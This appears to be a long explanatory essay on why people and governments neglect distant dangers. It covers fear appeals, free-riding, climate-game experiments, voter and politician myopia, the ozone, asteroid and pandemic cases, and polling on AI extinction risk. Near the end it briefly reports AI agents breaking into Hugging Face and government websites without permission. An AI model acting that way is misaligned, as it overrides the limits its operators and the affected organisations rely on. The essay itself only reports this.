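Response efficacy, the belief that a proposed action would reduce the danger, is central to protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975. According to the theory, people judge how severe and how likely a threat is, whether the recommended action works, whether they could carry it out and what they would have to give up to do so. Frightened people tend to act when they see an effective response, but when they see none, they may try to control the fear instead by denying the danger or refusing to think about it.

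If r is zero, the inequality implies that a person will refuse to pay, though she may still believe the danger is real. Protection motivation theory also implies that her despair about the remedy can lower q or stop her from thinking about the danger at all.

Most of the evidence comes from studies of fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by describing frightening consequences. In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave students leaflets about tetanus, some more frightening than others. The more frightening leaflets strengthened students' intentions to get vaccinated but did not clearly make them more likely to go to the clinic. Many more students went when they were also given a campus map and asked to plan the visit. The vaccine was equally effective for everyone, so the experiment shows the value of making an action easy more than the value of response efficacy.

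A large 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals generally worked, and worked better when the message also assured people that the recommended action was effective. It found no conditions in which they reliably backfired. So the research supports the idea that people do more when they believe in the remedy, but offers little support for the idea that a frightening message without a remedy makes them do less than they would with no message.

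A 2014 study by Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay provides better evidence that views about a remedy can affect belief in the danger. American Republicans were more likely to accept a forecast of global warming when the proposed remedy relied on the free market than when it relied on government regulation. The forecast was the same, so the remedy must have affected how credible they found it. This fits Marshall's suggestion that people who dread the cost of prevention choose not to believe in the problem, though the study concerns dislike of a remedy rather than despair about it.

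Fear appeals mostly concern smoking, vaccination and similar choices, in which the person who acts gets most of the benefit. The earlier finding that people who adapt to climate change tend to believe in the protective measures also concerns such choices. Someone can be confident that a smoke alarm works and that she can install it, but she has much less reason to think that her own efforts will prevent a nuclear war.

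### Paying for a benefit that everyone shares

Even a remedy that is certain to work may cost the person who pays for it more than it saves her. Suppose a woman can spend $1,000 on cutting her emissions, which prevents $3,000 of climate damage spread evenly over 8 billion people. Humanity gains $2,000 overall, but her own share of the benefit is less than a millionth of a dollar, so she loses almost the entire $1,000. If everybody paid, each person would spend $1,000 and avoid $3,000 of damage. Yet whatever the others do, she is almost $1,000 better off if she doesn't pay. Economists use the term free-riding for enjoying such a benefit while leaving others to pay for it.

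Patience would make almost no difference. If the benefit is worth $3,000 after 30 years of discounting, with w(30) at 0.40, its undiscounted value is $7,500, and her share is still less than a millionth of a dollar.

Countries have the same problem on a larger scale. If a country that suffers 5 per cent of the world's climate damage spends $1 billion to prevent $3 billion of that damage, it saves itself only $150 million. It would have to suffer more than a third of the damage to profit from acting alone.

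But free-riding can't explain every refusal. The woman in the example should still vote for a tax that binds everyone in the world, because she would gain $2,000. She should also support a compulsory national tax if the country keeps the benefits, as it does with flood defences. And she will pay voluntarily if she values a stranger's dollar at more than a third of her own.

Some people will pay their share but don't want to be the only ones who do. Milinski and Innocenti note that people may be less inclined to act for the environment if they think others aren't acting. Someone who holds back for this reason would be more willing to pay if she learned that her neighbours had begun to, whereas a pure free-rider still wouldn't pay.

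### The climate game

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2017) describes how Manfred Milinski and colleagues turned this problem into a laboratory game in 2008. Six players each receive €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps whatever they have left; otherwise, they probably lose it.

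When the risk of loss was 90 per cent, each player would keep €20 for certain if the group shared the cost equally, but only €4 on average if nobody paid. Yet only about half the groups reached the target. Delay can't explain these failures, because players learned the result at the end of the game.

Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, changed the reward. Players now kept their unspent money whatever happened, but a group that reached €120 also earned a bonus of €45 per player. A group that missed the target had a 90 per cent chance of losing the bonus. Some groups would receive the bonus in cash the next day and others seven weeks later. For the rest, the researchers would spend it on planting oak trees, which would absorb carbon dioxide over several decades. Hurlstone, Price and colleagues, in *Activating the legacy motive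 mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, repeated the next-day and tree versions with 180 people at an Australian university, with the same amounts in dollars. They also added a version in which players read messages about the legacy they would leave.

| Experiment | Bonus | Groups that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Jacquet and colleagues | Cash the next day | 7 of 10 |
| Jacquet and colleagues | Trees | 0 of 11 |
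| Hurlstone and colleagues | Cash the next day | 9 of 10 |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | Trees | 2 of 10 |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | Trees, with messages about legacy | 7 of 10 |

The seven-week delay also reduced cooperation, but less than the trees did. Christoph Hauert, a researcher on the original study, concluded in UBC Science's *Delayed gratification hurts climate change cooperation* that "even groups gravitate towards instant gratification". Walsh (2013), in Time magazine's *Why We Don’t Care About Saving Our Grandchildren From Climate Change*, took the result as evidence that few people will accept pain now for their grandchildren's sake, and argued for policies with immediate benefits, such as cleaner air.

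The experiment doesn't support quite so strong a conclusion. The comparison between one day and seven weeks changes only the payment date, so it is a fair test of delay. But β should reduce the value of both payments about equally, and a δ of 0.97 a year reduces the later one's value by less than half a per cent, so neither explains much of the fall in cooperation. Some players may have doubted that the money would come, or disliked waiting for it.

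The tree version changed much more than the date of the bonus. The bonus went to other people instead of the players, and many people shared it. It also came in a different "currency" from cash, as the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, points out. A selfish player in this version would finish with €20 if the group shared the cost and €40 if nobody paid, even if the trees grew overnight. To isolate delay, researchers would have to compare a benefit for strangers tomorrow with the same benefit for strangers in 50 years.

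A player's decision also depends on what she expects the others to do. If the other five have already put in €100, the sixth player's €20 raises the chance of planting €270 worth of trees from 10 per cent to 100. She should pay if she values a euro spent on trees at more than about 8 cents. If she expects the group to fall well short, her money will probably only help pay for a newspaper advertisement about the climate, which the common fund financed in every version of the game. Players who cared about future people could therefore still have kept their money. The game is also easier than real climate policy because one player's contribution can decide the outcome, which is true of hardly anyone's contribution in real life.

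The legacy messages raised the average group's contribution from $77 to $105, close to the $117 that groups contributed for next-day cash. Contributions rose even though the benefits were just as distant, so a long delay doesn't make cooperation impossible. But the messages were about players' responsibility to protect future generations, which made it obvious what the researchers hoped to see. With only ten groups in each version, the size of the increase is also very uncertain.

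### Deciding alone and deciding together

A recent experiment separates free-riding from concern for later generations. *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, a preprint by Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), describes a game in which five "generations" take turns drawing on a stock of 60 units. The stock renews itself for the next generation if the current one takes 30 units or fewer; otherwise, later generations get nothing. In one version, a single person decides for each generation. In the other, three people decide at the same time without talking, and each can take up to 20 units.

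Among people deciding alone for the first generation, 97.8 per cent took no more than half of what they could, compared with 69.9 per cent when three people decided together. At the lower rate, the chance that all three will restrain themselves is about 34 per cent. The stock lasted longer than this suggests because some people took much less than their share, offsetting those who took more.

A lone decision-maker gave up 30 units by showing restraint and each member of a trio gave up only 10, yet restraint was less common in the trios. Bayle and colleagues think that some players cared about later generations but expected the others to take too much, which would make their own sacrifice pointless. Others may have told themselves that their partners would save the stock without their help.

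The later generations in this game were other participants in the same experiment, so nobody had to care about people born 50 years from now. The results show that a group can ruin things for its successors even when nearly all its members would have spared them if deciding alone. The experiment didn't measure how much worse the outcome would be with a real delay.

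## How elected officials handle rare and distant disasters

A government can neglect a danger even when all its ministers believe the experts. Suppose a minister is deciding whether to build a defence against a flood that has a 1 per cent chance of coming each year. The chance that it comes during her four-year term is just under 4 per cent, so there is about a 96 per cent chance that voters will have seen the cost of the defence but no benefit by the next election. Even if the flood comes and the defence holds, they won't see the damage it prevented.

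The minister may be perfectly patient and still spend the money on schools. If she is weighing her career rather than the country's interest, L in the inequality is only the part of the flood loss that voters would blame on her, not the whole loss. This argument assumes that voters don't reward preparation and that politicians act on what they think voters want, and political scientists have tested both assumptions.

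### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether the president's party did better in a county after the federal government spent more there on disaster relief, or on preparedness such as flood control. They used county results from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

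Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person increased the party's vote share there by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

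Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total, assuming a 4 per cent interest rate and defences that lose 6 per cent of their value a year. Their margin of error implies a range of roughly $3 to $27 for the total. These figures are averages for projects the government had already chosen, and further spending might prevent less damage per dollar.

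Impatience on the scale measured in experiments can't easily explain why voters ignored such a good investment. Even if all of the $7.37 of damage that a dollar prevents in one cycle would have come four years later, someone who discounts at 33 per cent a year and has a β of 0.75 would value preventing it at about $1.80. The deal is even better for the county's voters, because taxpayers across the country pay for the project. Voters probably didn't know about the projects or didn't believe in them.

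Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than others, so confusion about which president deserved the credit doesn't seem to be the reason. Larger projects did no better either. Voters did reward relief payments to individuals, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward preparedness money paid directly to them.

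They also found that relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief over three years, and concluded that shortsightedness probably wasn't the cause. But this comparison tests voters' memory, and a voter could remember three years of spending perfectly and still care little about a flood ten years from now. Their title uses "myopic" in a different sense, to mean unwilling to spend before a disaster has happened.

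A disaster can change voters' minds for a while, even far from where it happened. The year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64 per cent of Californians who voted on a $4.1 billion plan for flood control supported it, although most of them lived far from the levees it would repair. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there called flood protection the top concern. The questions differed, which exaggerates the fall, but the fall fits the idea that people worry about dangers they can easily remember.

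### Whether politicians are less patient than citizens

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to sitting members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and compared their answers with ordinary citizens' answers. In one task, people chose between having $10 million to build a community centre in six months and waiting two years for a larger guaranteed sum. The study's supporting materials give the average sum people would wait for.

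| Country | Politicians ($ million) | Citizens ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Canada | 13.8 | 14.9 |
| Israel | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| All three | 14.3 | 14.6 |

These averages are very close, although the article's abstract calls politicians' time preferences "distinct". If the extra money only compensates people for waiting another 18 months, the averages imply annual discount rates of about 27 per cent for politicians and 29 per cent for citizens. Both rates probably overstate impatience, since a $20 million centre may not be twice as useful as a $10 million one.

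The researchers told some participants that an election was coming. Politicians who were told this wanted about $0.6 million more than those who weren't, a difference within the margin of error. The shift was larger among politicians with safe seats than among those with vulnerable ones. If fear of losing office made politicians impatient, the vulnerable ones should have shifted more, but this difference could also be due to chance.

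Politicians reacted strongly to wording. In a version of Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a deadly disease, 41 per cent of politicians chose the riskier programme when the outcomes were described as gains, and 80 per cent did when they were described as losses. Among citizens, the share rose from 36 to 71 per cent. So politicians may well gamble on inaction in the way Johnson and Levin suggested. The problem involves no delay, however, so these results are not evidence of present bias.

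### What politicians think voters want

In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) asked more than 1,500 Canadian local politicians to imagine a busy bridge in very poor condition. The politicians could choose between emergency repairs that would last 10 years and a new bridge that would last at least 60 years but take five years to build and disrupt traffic throughout.

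Most politicians chose the new bridge in each of the three annual surveys. After the first year, the researchers rewrote the description to stress the traffic jams and residents' frustration, and support for the new bridge fell by about 12 percentage points. In the new description, the emergency repairs also took ten weeks instead of four months, so some politicians may have switched because the repairs looked better.

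The politicians also rated voters on a scale from short-term to long-term focus. About 48 per cent thought voters leaned towards the short term, and 35 per cent towards the long term. Politicians who rated voters as most short-term were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who rated them as most long-term. The researchers' estimates imply that 52 per cent of those who rated voters as most short-term would still choose the new bridge under the harsher description.

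This is a correlation, and politicians who favor new bridges may assume that voters do too. The survey found no sign that politicians became more short-sighted as an election approached. But Canadian local politicians usually win re-election, and a bridge visibly falling apart is very different from a disaster that may never happen.

Voters don't describe themselves as especially short-sighted. Americans surveyed by Law and colleagues wanted governments to look many generations ahead, and in Finland a long delay only slightly reduced support for policies. But when researchers asked politicians and citizens in 11 countries, politicians in nearly all of them were more likely than citizens to think that voters focus on the short term. Cronert and Nyman, who studied Swedish local politicians, point out that researchers had long assumed, without checking, how policymakers see trade-offs between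 the short and long term.

The politicians could still be right about elections. Survey respondents learn about a policy's benefits from the survey itself, but a county's voters may never hear that anyone strengthened the levee. So voters may sincerely want long-term policies and still fail to reward the politicians who adopt them.

### When governments invest for the long term

Some governments do impose costs today for the sake of later benefits. In his 2011 book *Governing for the Long Term*, Alan Jacobs studied pension reforms in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, and argued that all three of the following conditions must be met. Politicians must feel safe enough from punishment at the next election, expect the investment to leave society better off in the long run, and have the institutional capacity to impose the costs on groups that would rather block the plan or make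 others pay.

These conditions are all separate from how patient politicians are. A very patient government could still fail because it was about to lose office, doubted that the plan would work, or couldn't get it past a powerful lobby.

Politicians can lower the political risk of an unpopular policy by delaying its effects. In 1983 the US Congress voted to raise the full pension age from 65 to 67, but the change didn't start to take effect until 2000. Present-biased voters should accept such a plan more readily than an immediate cut. But the delay also gave workers time to plan, and most of the politicians who voted for the increase had retired by the time it took effect.

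### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. American shoppers began to avoid spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most of them, although nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone that they could attribute to CFCs. If people had evolved to ignore remote threats, we would expect governments to have done nothing until the ozone layer was visibly failing.

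In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole, two dozen countries signed a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later agreements turned the cut into a near-complete phase-out. The ozone layer over Antarctica will probably not return to its 1980 state until the 2060s, so the governments that signed were acting for a benefit that would take some 80 years to arrive in full.

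CFC producers had fought regulation for years, but in 1986 DuPont, the largest, came out in favour of international limits. It could expect to sell the substitutes. The United States also had little reason to leave the work to other countries. In a 2007 article comparing the Montreal and Kyoto treaties, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cited official estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them benefits of about $3.6 trillion. Even if no other country had acted, the US benefit would have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost.

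The benefits of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, were also decades away. Sunstein cited an estimate that it would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it only $12 billion in benefits, though many later estimates of climate damage are much higher. Before the negotiations finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy. The binding targets didn't apply until 2008, so most of the costs lay in the future too. Under present bias, this delay should have made the treaty easier to accept, but the senators objected to who would pay and how much.

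### Asteroids

An asteroid more than a kilometre wide, big enough to cause a global disaster, hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and none has hit in recorded history. Yet in the 1990s members of the US Congress pressed NASA to search for these asteroids, and in 1998 the agency set out to find 90 per cent of them within ten years. It reached the target a few years late.

In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. Funding came slowly, with a search budget of about $4 million in 2009 and $40 million in 2014, and NASA had found fewer than half of the objects by the deadline. By 2019 the budget for planetary defence as a whole was about $150 million. In a September 2022 test that cost roughly $325 million, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that posed no danger, and shortened its orbit around a larger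 one by about half an hour.

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60 per cent of Americans said that watching for asteroids that might hit the Earth should be a top priority for NASA, compared with 12 per cent for sending astronauts back to the Moon. NASA spends far more on the Moon, so public opinion doesn't explain how it divides its money. But the survey does suggest that people can take an extremely remote danger seriously when asked about it.

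The danger had also become easier to picture. Fragments of a comet struck Jupiter in 1994, leaving dark scars larger than Earth, and two popular films in 1998 depicted asteroid and comet impacts. A smaller object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than a thousand people. Availability may have helped, although Congress had begun asking about asteroids before any of these events.

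### Pandemics

Pandemics are much more likely, and the next one could start this year. Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021 that an outbreak on the scale of Covid-19 has about a 2 per cent chance of occurring each year. Governments tend to approve large sums during an outbreak and then let the money run down. In 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an international panel, called this pattern a cycle of "panic and neglect".

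After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress gave about $940 million in 2002 to help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies. By 2020 the annual sum had fallen to $675 million, a cut of about half after inflation. The government handed out some 85 million protective masks from the national stockpile during the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and didn't replace most of them. Even after Covid-19 struck, Congress didn't approve President Biden's 2022 request for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics.

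Governments have sometimes prepared before an outbreak at home. In 2005 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic, when bird flu had killed dozens of people in Asia but none in the United States. Congress provided most of it over the next year. Interest in these preparations then faded, as it did with the others.

Preparing for a pandemic costs little compared with the expected loss. In 2021 a panel set up by the G20 group of large economies called for an extra $15 billion a year in international funding. The International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. If a pandemic that costly has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, the average loss is about $276 billion a year. The extra funding would then pay for itself if it prevented only 6 per cent of the damage, and most of that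 benefit doesn't depend on the distant future.

### What separates action from neglect

The table sets the cases side by side. The entries for trust and opposition are rough judgements.

| | Ozone | Asteroids | Pandemics before 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Decades for most of the harm | Unknown, probably many thousands of years for a large impact | Unknown, possibly months |
| Probability | High, according to most atmospheric scientists by 1987 | 1 in 500,000 a year for a large impact | About 2 per cent a year |
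| Cost | About $21 billion for the United States | $4 million to $150 million a year, plus the deflection test | An extra $15 billion a year worldwide |
| Trust in experts | Industry disputed the science at first | High | Fairly high |
| Visible remedy | Substitutes for CFCs | A catalogue of objects, then a deflection test | Stockpiles and disease monitoring, which few people notice |
| Organised opposition | Strong until 1986 | Almost none | Little |
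| Response | A treaty before most of the harm | Early but underfunded | Repeated bursts of spending |

Delay doesn't explain why officials handled the other dangers better than pandemics, since a pandemic could arrive soonest and got the most erratic response. Probability doesn't explain it either. If a large asteroid killed a quarter of the world's 8 billion people, the risk would average 4,000 deaths a year, while a 2 per cent annual chance of a pandemic that kills 15 million people averages 300,000. Trust in experts doesn't clearly explain the difference, and pandemic funding ran down without much organised opposition.

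Cost may matter more. A few million dollars for telescopes is a tiny part of a national budget, so a handful of interested scientists and legislators can get it approved without persuading the public. The ozone treaty cost much more, but it gave producers a new market and its member countries large benefits of their own. It may also matter whether a remedy needs continued spending. A factory that has switched to a substitute for CFCs has little reason to switch back, but a government has to pay for masks and disease monitoring every year, including years without a pandemic.

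Even the contrast between asteroids and pandemics depends on how one measures neglect. The United States spent several times as much on those health emergency grants in 2020 as on planetary defence, so pandemics look neglected only when spending is compared with the damage they do.

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, offers a different explanation in a 2016 article, "The Tragedy of the Uncommons". In the tragedy of the commons, many people each slightly overuse a shared resource, and they can usually see it running down. Wiener argues that societies neglect some extreme dangers because those dangers are so uncommon. People have no memory of a similar event to alarm them, and very large numbers of deaths leave them numb. The threat of punishment or lawsuits doesn't deter those who create the danger, because the damage could exceed what they could pay, or the disaster could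 destroy the courts.

Wiener's theory implies that a danger can be neglected even if it might strike tomorrow, so it explains the neglect of flood defences and pandemic planning better than present bias does. Asteroids fit the theory less well because they are the rarest danger in the table, although the comet and the films may have made up for the lack of experience. Covid-19 also fits poorly, because in 2022 everyone in Congress could remember a pandemic. Memory may have faded as quickly as it did in New Orleans, or voters may have been tired of the subject.

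These cases count against the idea that people are *unable* to respond to remote threats, because one clear exception refutes a universal claim. But we can't tell from them which factor matters most. With three cases and six factors, many explanations will fit, and writers discuss the ozone treaty so often because it succeeded. A fairer test would start with every global danger that a body such as the US National Academy of Sciences warned about in a given period, such as the 1970s, and check which ones governments acted on.

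## How the public and governments respond to warnings about advanced AI

Many people who warn about advanced AI now expect the danger within years, so their warnings are a good test of whether people fail to respond because a danger is remote. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. With a yearly discount factor (δ) of 0.97 and a present-bias factor (β) of 0.75, a harm ten years away keeps 55 per cent of its weight, while a harm 50 years away keeps only 16 per cent. Discounting therefore gives someone who accepts Hubinger's timeframe much less reason to neglect his warning than to neglect one about the 2070s.

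### Whether people accept the dates

Many people don't seem to expect anything dramatic from AI in the next ten years. In spring 2026, the polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens how AI compared with professionals at various tasks, and how it would compare in a decade. The table gives the share who thought AI was, or would be, better.

| Task | Now | In a decade |
|---|---|---|
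| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

Except in diagnosis, people expected AI to make almost no progress in ten years. Some may have just repeated their answers from one list to the next. But 54 per cent of the same sample thought that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so "eventually", with no date specified. Many Americans may believe that AI will surpass people, but not soon. They would then think a catastrophe within the decade unlikely, however patient they were.

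*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of when the Swedish public expects various AI developments, concludes that people think the most transformative ones are unlikely. It warns that this could lead governments to spend too little on long-term safety. The dates people gave did not correlate significantly with their education or gender.

In a study published in the Journal of Politics, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of the date directly. They told some Americans that experts expected AI to transform the economy by 2026, others by 2030 and others by 2060. The earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to machines, but hardly affected their support for retraining schemes or a universal basic income. At a δ of 0.97, moving a harm from 2060 to 2026 should multiply its weight by 2.8, so steady discounting predicts a sizeable change. However,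 the forecasts also barely changed people's own views of when jobs would be lost, so many respondents may not have believed the date they read. The study also concerned unemployment, and people might react differently to a date for extinction.

### How likely people think a catastrophe is

When polls offer words instead of percentages, many people say AI might destroy humanity. Public First, a research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for the news site Politico on 13–15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent saw a moderate one. The firm asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. In each of the six countries, 55 to 65 per cent of respondents chose one of those three answers, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*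 (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

The median respondent in the United States saw a "moderate" risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of college graduates, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2 per cent. One person could easily give both answers, since a 2 per cent chance of losing everyone is arguably more than a moderate risk. It is harder to take literally the 17 per cent who said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity soon. People who believed that would have little reason to pay into a pension, and nothing suggests that a sixth of Americans have stopped doing so.

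### Worry when asked

YouGov has asked Americans several times since 2023 how concerned they are, if at all, that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Repeated questions like this are valuable because comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare, as Our World in Data points out. The table combines results from YouGov's large 2023 poll, a late 2024 poll that MarketingProfs reported, YouGov (2025) and the spring 2026 survey.

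| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 46% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Public concern fell by ten points, then returned to its starting level by the spring of 2026. Over the same three years, AI improved greatly and many specialists brought their forecasts forward. If people's worry depended mainly on how close experts thought a danger was, concern should have risen.

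The question is also ambiguous. Two people who give extinction the same low probability may answer differently, one saying she is concerned because it would be so terrible and the other saying he isn't because it probably won't happen. The answers therefore mix probability (q) and loss (L), and a rise in concern doesn't show which has changed.

Wording can change the results. In another survey in March 2026, YouGov found that 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That category includes AI, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so concern about it should be at least as high as concern about AI alone, yet it was four points lower. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it may also arise because AI is easier to picture than "a technology". Travellers similarly offered more for insurance against a bomb on one flight than for cover on the whole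 trip.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports a much higher figure, with 73 per cent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone can have this concern without thinking that AI will end the human race. When asked to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own.

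### Worry without priority

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), an article in the online magazine The Argument, reports on a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June. About 27 per cent said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent of all those surveyed named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

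These figures imply that about 7 per cent of the voters who thought extinction likely (2 of the 27 percentage points) put AI in their top two, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else. Voters who believed that AI would probably kill everyone were therefore hardly more likely to treat it as a priority, although rounding makes the exact gap uncertain. Present bias isn't strong enough to explain such a low priority among people who expect the disaster soon. If someone thought extinction 50 per cent likely and present bias cut the weight they gave it to 0.55, the danger would still count for more than a quarter as much as certain, immediate extinction, and would easily outrank the price of petrol.

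Something else must be weakening the link. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters who don't see AI affecting their own lives. People may also say "likely" without having a definite probability in mind, as they seem to do when pollsters ask for a percentage, or they may see no remedy. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, who brought up the film *Terminator* but worried most that self-driving trucks would take his job. Of the wider danger he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He is only one man, but he illustrates two of the mechanisms, because a film supplied the example and a low r made further thought seem pointless.

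Far more people agree that reducing the risk from AI should be a priority than name it as one. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the statement in a July 2023 poll, but only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. As in Coleman and colleagues' surveys, respondents could agree without ranking the risk against other issues.

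### Support for rules that have a cost

Some pollsters mention a tradeoff when they ask about AI regulation. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a collection by the advocacy group Public Citizen, includes a Gallup question on whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports on a Fox News poll with a choice between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Politico gave respondents a choice between a pause and continued work on models that could bring large benefits.

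| Source | Date of poll | What the alternative offered | Chose safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | September 2025 | Faster development | 80% |
| Balara | December 2025 | Staying ahead of China | About 80% |
| The Straits Times | September 2026 | Staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Faster development | 86% |
| The Blaze | September 2026 | Benefits of more powerful AI | 48% |

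Support was much lower in the last row, where the safety option was an outright pause and respondents could weigh it against large benefits. In that poll, 31 per cent wanted development to continue and 22 per cent didn't know. We would expect this from the inequality, because a pause raises C. People may also like safety standards but doubt that a pause would work. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

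None of these questions asked respondents to give up their own money. The losses from slower progress would come later and fall largely on companies and investors, so present bias would do little to reduce support for slowing down. Support for a tax of $300 a year might be much lower.

Advocacy groups report similar majorities. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, almost two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative it offered. Advocacy groups can choose which alternatives to offer, and few people will pick one that sounds reckless, but the independent polls also show that most Americans want stricter rules.

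LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports on a poll by Opinium in which almost a quarter of British adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could one day threaten humanity. Nearly all of them had cut down rather than stopped. If their answers are accurate, millions of people gave up a small convenience today because of a future danger, even though one person's restraint makes no difference to the risk. But people often misremember what they do, and someone who had simply lost interest in chatbots might cite the warnings as a more respectable reason.

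### After the incidents of summer 2026

In July OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that agents from major companies also breached the websites of research institutions and several government agencies. In September an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over fears of extinction, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown.

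These events gave people vivid examples of AI acting without permission. If a lack of examples had been holding concern down, it should have jumped. The polls that allow some comparison over time show smaller changes:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August | 39% in September |
| AI does more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | Little different in March | 53% in September |
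| AI is developing too fast (different pollsters) | 71% in May | 64% in September |

The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll took it to its highest reading since March, but the rise is within the margin of error. The May figure comes from an Economist/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and the September one from the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. Those two polls used different samples and methods, so the apparent fall between them probably doesn't reflect a real change in opinion. A large rise in concern should still have shown up in at least one of these polls. Most Americans were already uneasy in February, when the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly.

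Other changes in public opinion began before the July break-in. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. The survey can't show how much of that increase came after the break-in, and angry people may care more about jobs than about rogue agents. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports that 71 per cent of Americans in June expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent two years before.

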